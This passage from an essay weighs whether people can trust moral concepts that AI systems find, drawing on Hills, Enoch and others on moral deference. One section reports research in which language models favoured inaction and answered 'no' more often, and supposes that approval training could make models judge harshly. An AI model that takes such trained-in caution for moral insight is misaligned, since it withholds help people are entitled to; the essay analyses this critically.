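| Small trial | Unclear, because complaints might rise | Passes, by Gregory's account of his sister's household | Fails if the trial counts the children's welfare |

Narrow reflective equilibrium does worst, since it would have rejected both moral discoveries and kept the harmful category. Wide reflective equilibrium would have done better, because Gregory's argument gave Christians a reason to revise their view of slavery. Requiring a concept to explain several wrongs would have counted against Gregory, so explaining several wrongs should count in a concept's favour without being required.

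An unfamiliar concept could pass some of these tests before people changed their standards. People can recognise their own distress, and a trial can reduce it, before anyone agrees on what was wrong. A concept can also pass the test of reasons if it appeals to something people already care about. If it required them to care about something entirely new, they would have no reason to accept it until they had partly accepted it. Neither moral discovery in the table required this, so history gives little guidance about such a concept.

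### Taking a machine's word for it

If people couldn't assess a concept in these ways, they would have to rely on the machine's judgement. Philosophers call this moral deference. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) uses the example of someone wondering whether it is acceptable to eat meat. They can reasonably trust a friend who tells them that animals suffer, but it seems odd simply to trust the friend's view that eating animals is wrong. This is puzzling if the friend is reliable and the person could gain moral knowledge by trusting them.

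Hills argues that people should aim to understand why an act is right or wrong, not just know that it is. Hills defines this understanding as six abilities. Someone who has it can follow an explanation and give one in their own words. They can also reason from the explanation to the moral conclusion, and from the conclusion back to the explanation, both in the original case and in similar ones. Someone who had studied a machine concept's prototypes might sort similar cases correctly but be unable to explain any of them.

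Suppose a seriously ill friend asks you to help her kill herself, and you follow the advice of a priest you rightly trust. Hills argues that you may know the right thing to do, but you are not acting for the reasons that make it right, so your act lacks full moral worth. She still thinks deference is sometimes acceptable. Children need it to learn about morality, and adults may need it when they lack important experience or judge badly.

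The philosopher Karen Jones describes a man of this kind, whom Hills also discusses. Peter opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it, except in obvious cases. When women tell him that certain men are sexist, he sometimes can't see why, even after they explain. Jones argues that he should believe them anyway. People might one day be in Peter's position with a machine, but he has better grounds for trust. The women have experienced sexism themselves, and in the obvious cases he can see that they are right.

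### Identifying a moral expert

Deference makes sense only if people can identify a person or machine worth trusting. Anyone can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but people have no equally independent way to check moral advice. Those who can check it by moral reasoning may not need it, while those who can't may be unable to recognise a good adviser.

Hills replies that an adviser needs only enough experience and judgement to be right about the question at hand, not about everything. This helps with human advisers, but an unfamiliar concept may apply to situations that nobody knows how to judge. A Forethought podcast interview raises the similar question of whether people could tell if an AI were superhuman at philosophy, since it is hard to evaluate philosophy beyond one's own level.

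One could check the advice by looking at what happens to people who follow it. If their lives repeatedly improve when nothing else has changed, the advice was probably good. But doing the right thing can make someone's life worse, as when an employee reports a crime and loses their job.

People might ignore a machine's record, even a good one, when they judge its moral advice. In one study, Landes and colleagues had participants interact with a language model that gave either appropriate advice or irrelevant and inappropriate advice. The model's earlier performance made no difference to how persuasive its later moral advice was.

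### The case for deference

David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that people have a moral duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. If you are right about a certain kind of question 70% of the time and an expert is right 90% of the time, deferring cuts your risk of error from 30% to 10%. Deference can therefore be admirable, and is sometimes morally required.

Enoch accepts that moral deference feels suspect and offers an explanation. Moral emotions usually concern something in particular, such as an animal's pain, rather than wrongness in general, so someone who knows only that an act is wrong has nothing specific to feel guilty or angry about. Enoch thinks people are uneasy about any opaque moral evidence, which would include an unexplained judgement from a machine.

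*The New Puzzle of Moral Deference* (2020) adds that Hills's kind of objection is too broad. If deference is suspect because it doesn't provide understanding, then so are intuition and many other ordinary ways of forming moral beliefs. This is a good reply to anyone who would reject a machine's judgement just because it came without an explanation, but it doesn't show that the machine is reliable.

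Robert Howell holds in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* that deference may almost always be the right choice when the alternative is a serious risk of doing wrong, but that it would still have been better to reach the answer without it. According to Hills, Howell is concerned about character. A person who accepts on trust that they should help the needy may feel no wish to help, and the belief may be unconnected to anything else they think. Hills replies that trust can be a first step, with the right feelings and connections coming later. It is harder to see how these would develop for a concept that nobody can explain.

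### A concept that predicts but cannot be explained

Suppose a hospital has a system that uses a concept nobody can state to mark some treatment plans as morally wrong. Staff investigate 100 of the marked plans and find a familiar moral problem in 90, such as a patient who had not understood the risks. They find nothing wrong with the other ten. Enoch's argument seems to support deferring to the system, because it looks right about 90% of the plans it marks.

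But the 90 successes show only that the system is good at finding wrongs that people already recognise. If it has a new moral concept, the evidence must be in the other ten cases, which could be discoveries or mistakes. Even a perfect record on familiar problems couldn't settle which they are.

Staff could still give the system's judgement some weight. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that an AI system's output should count as one reason among others, instead of replacing human judgement. How much weight to give it depends on what the staff would do in response. If asking the patient another question or waiting a day would do little harm, an unexplained warning might be enough. It would not justify doing something that almost everyone considers cruel, or punishing a doctor, who could not have followed a rule that nobody can state.

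*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses a distinction that Miranda Fricker took from the philosopher Edward Craig, between informants, whose testimony people engage with, and mere sources of information, such as thermometers. The hospital system is closer to a thermometer, because nobody can ask it to defend its judgement. People trust thermometers without any such defence, but they can check a thermometer against others and against the boiling point of water. The hospital has no comparable check for the ten unexplained cases.

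### Machines that propose and people who judge

Enoch has also suggested a role for AI that requires much less trust, in which it proposes moral hypotheses and people judge them. A system might propose that two practices people consider unrelated are wrong for the same reason, and offer supporting cases. People would accept the idea only if the reason convinced them. They would not need to trust the system, just as a chemist can test an idea that came from a dream without trusting the dream.

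This works only if people do the judging. Moral advice can persuade people even when it comes without reasons, so it would be better to show them the cases and arguments without the system's verdict. Researchers could also mix in deliberately bad hypotheses. If people accepted those as readily as the others, their acceptance would be weak evidence that a hypothesis was good.

The system would also influence people through its choice of hypotheses. If it generated 10,000, a person or a program would have to discard nearly all of them before people read the rest. Cao and Yang observe that human science partly solves a similar problem because many researchers pursue ideas that look unpromising by current standards. Different communities could likewise choose different moral hypotheses to examine, so no single company would decide which ones people saw.

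This caution would lead people to reject some good ideas. Most would probably have rejected Gregory's in 379, and people could not properly judge a hypothesis they were unable to understand. But they could return to a rejected hypothesis later, as they eventually did with the idea that slavery is wrong.

### Patterns produced by training

A concept that looks like a moral discovery may come from how developers trained the system. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama consistently favoured inaction over action in moral dilemmas and tended to answer "no" more often than "yes".

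Researchers looking for new moral concepts could easily misread such a bias. They might find a direction that separates cases where someone intervenes from cases where someone does nothing, and conclude that the model had discovered a subtle wrong in interfering with events. People could learn to sort cases the same way, and philosophers could supply reasons, since they have long debated whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. Researchers could check for this mistake by asking each question in two forms, such as "Should she step in?" and "Should she stay out of it?" If the model answered "no" to both, its answers would reflect the wording instead of a view about interference.

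Training on approval could have a similar effect. If raters preferred cautious answers, a model might learn to judge confident people harshly. Designers' values can also enter through the written principles they use in training. For example, a company might train a model to respect people's choices, then find that it condemns anyone who helps without asking first. People who had never seen the company's principles might think the model had found a new moral concept.

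Researchers could check whether the model had the concept before it was trained on raters' approval or written principles. If it did not, that training would be the likely source. They could also repeat the training with different raters or principles and see whether the concept changed. Neither check would be conclusive, because the training might have led the model to use a real distinction that it had not used before.

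Finding the concept in other developers' systems would be better evidence that it did not come from one company's choices, but systems can share biases. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidate concepts, two of which are worth adopting, and a test passes both of these along with 5% of the rest. About 52 would pass, so fewer than 4% of those would be worth adopting. A second test with the same error rate would leave only two or three bad candidates, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Two systems trained on the approval of similar raters would tend to make the same mistakes, so using one to check the other's candidates might remove almost none of the bad ones.

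No system would be free of such influences. *The Inconsistency Critique* argues, about AI systems' reports of their inner states, that "no training regime leaves testimony untainted". Researchers should therefore compare systems whose training differs as much as possible, including in the language of the text, the raters and the objective. The most useful comparison might be with a system that never learned from moral judgements, such as one trained to predict people's later health from records of what happened to them. If it grouped the same cases together, human approval would be a poor explanation for the grouping, although the grouping might still not be moral.

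A concept that appears in only one system could still be worthwhile, because that system might have found something that others missed. Forethought's interview also raises the possibility that selecting against moral reasoning that seems weird to people could lock in something mediocre. Approval training might therefore remove a good concept from every system that went through it. Recurrence also doesn't rule out that a concept reflects a widespread human prejudice. Systems trained on old legal records from many countries would probably all learn the concept of an illegitimate child, whoever built them.
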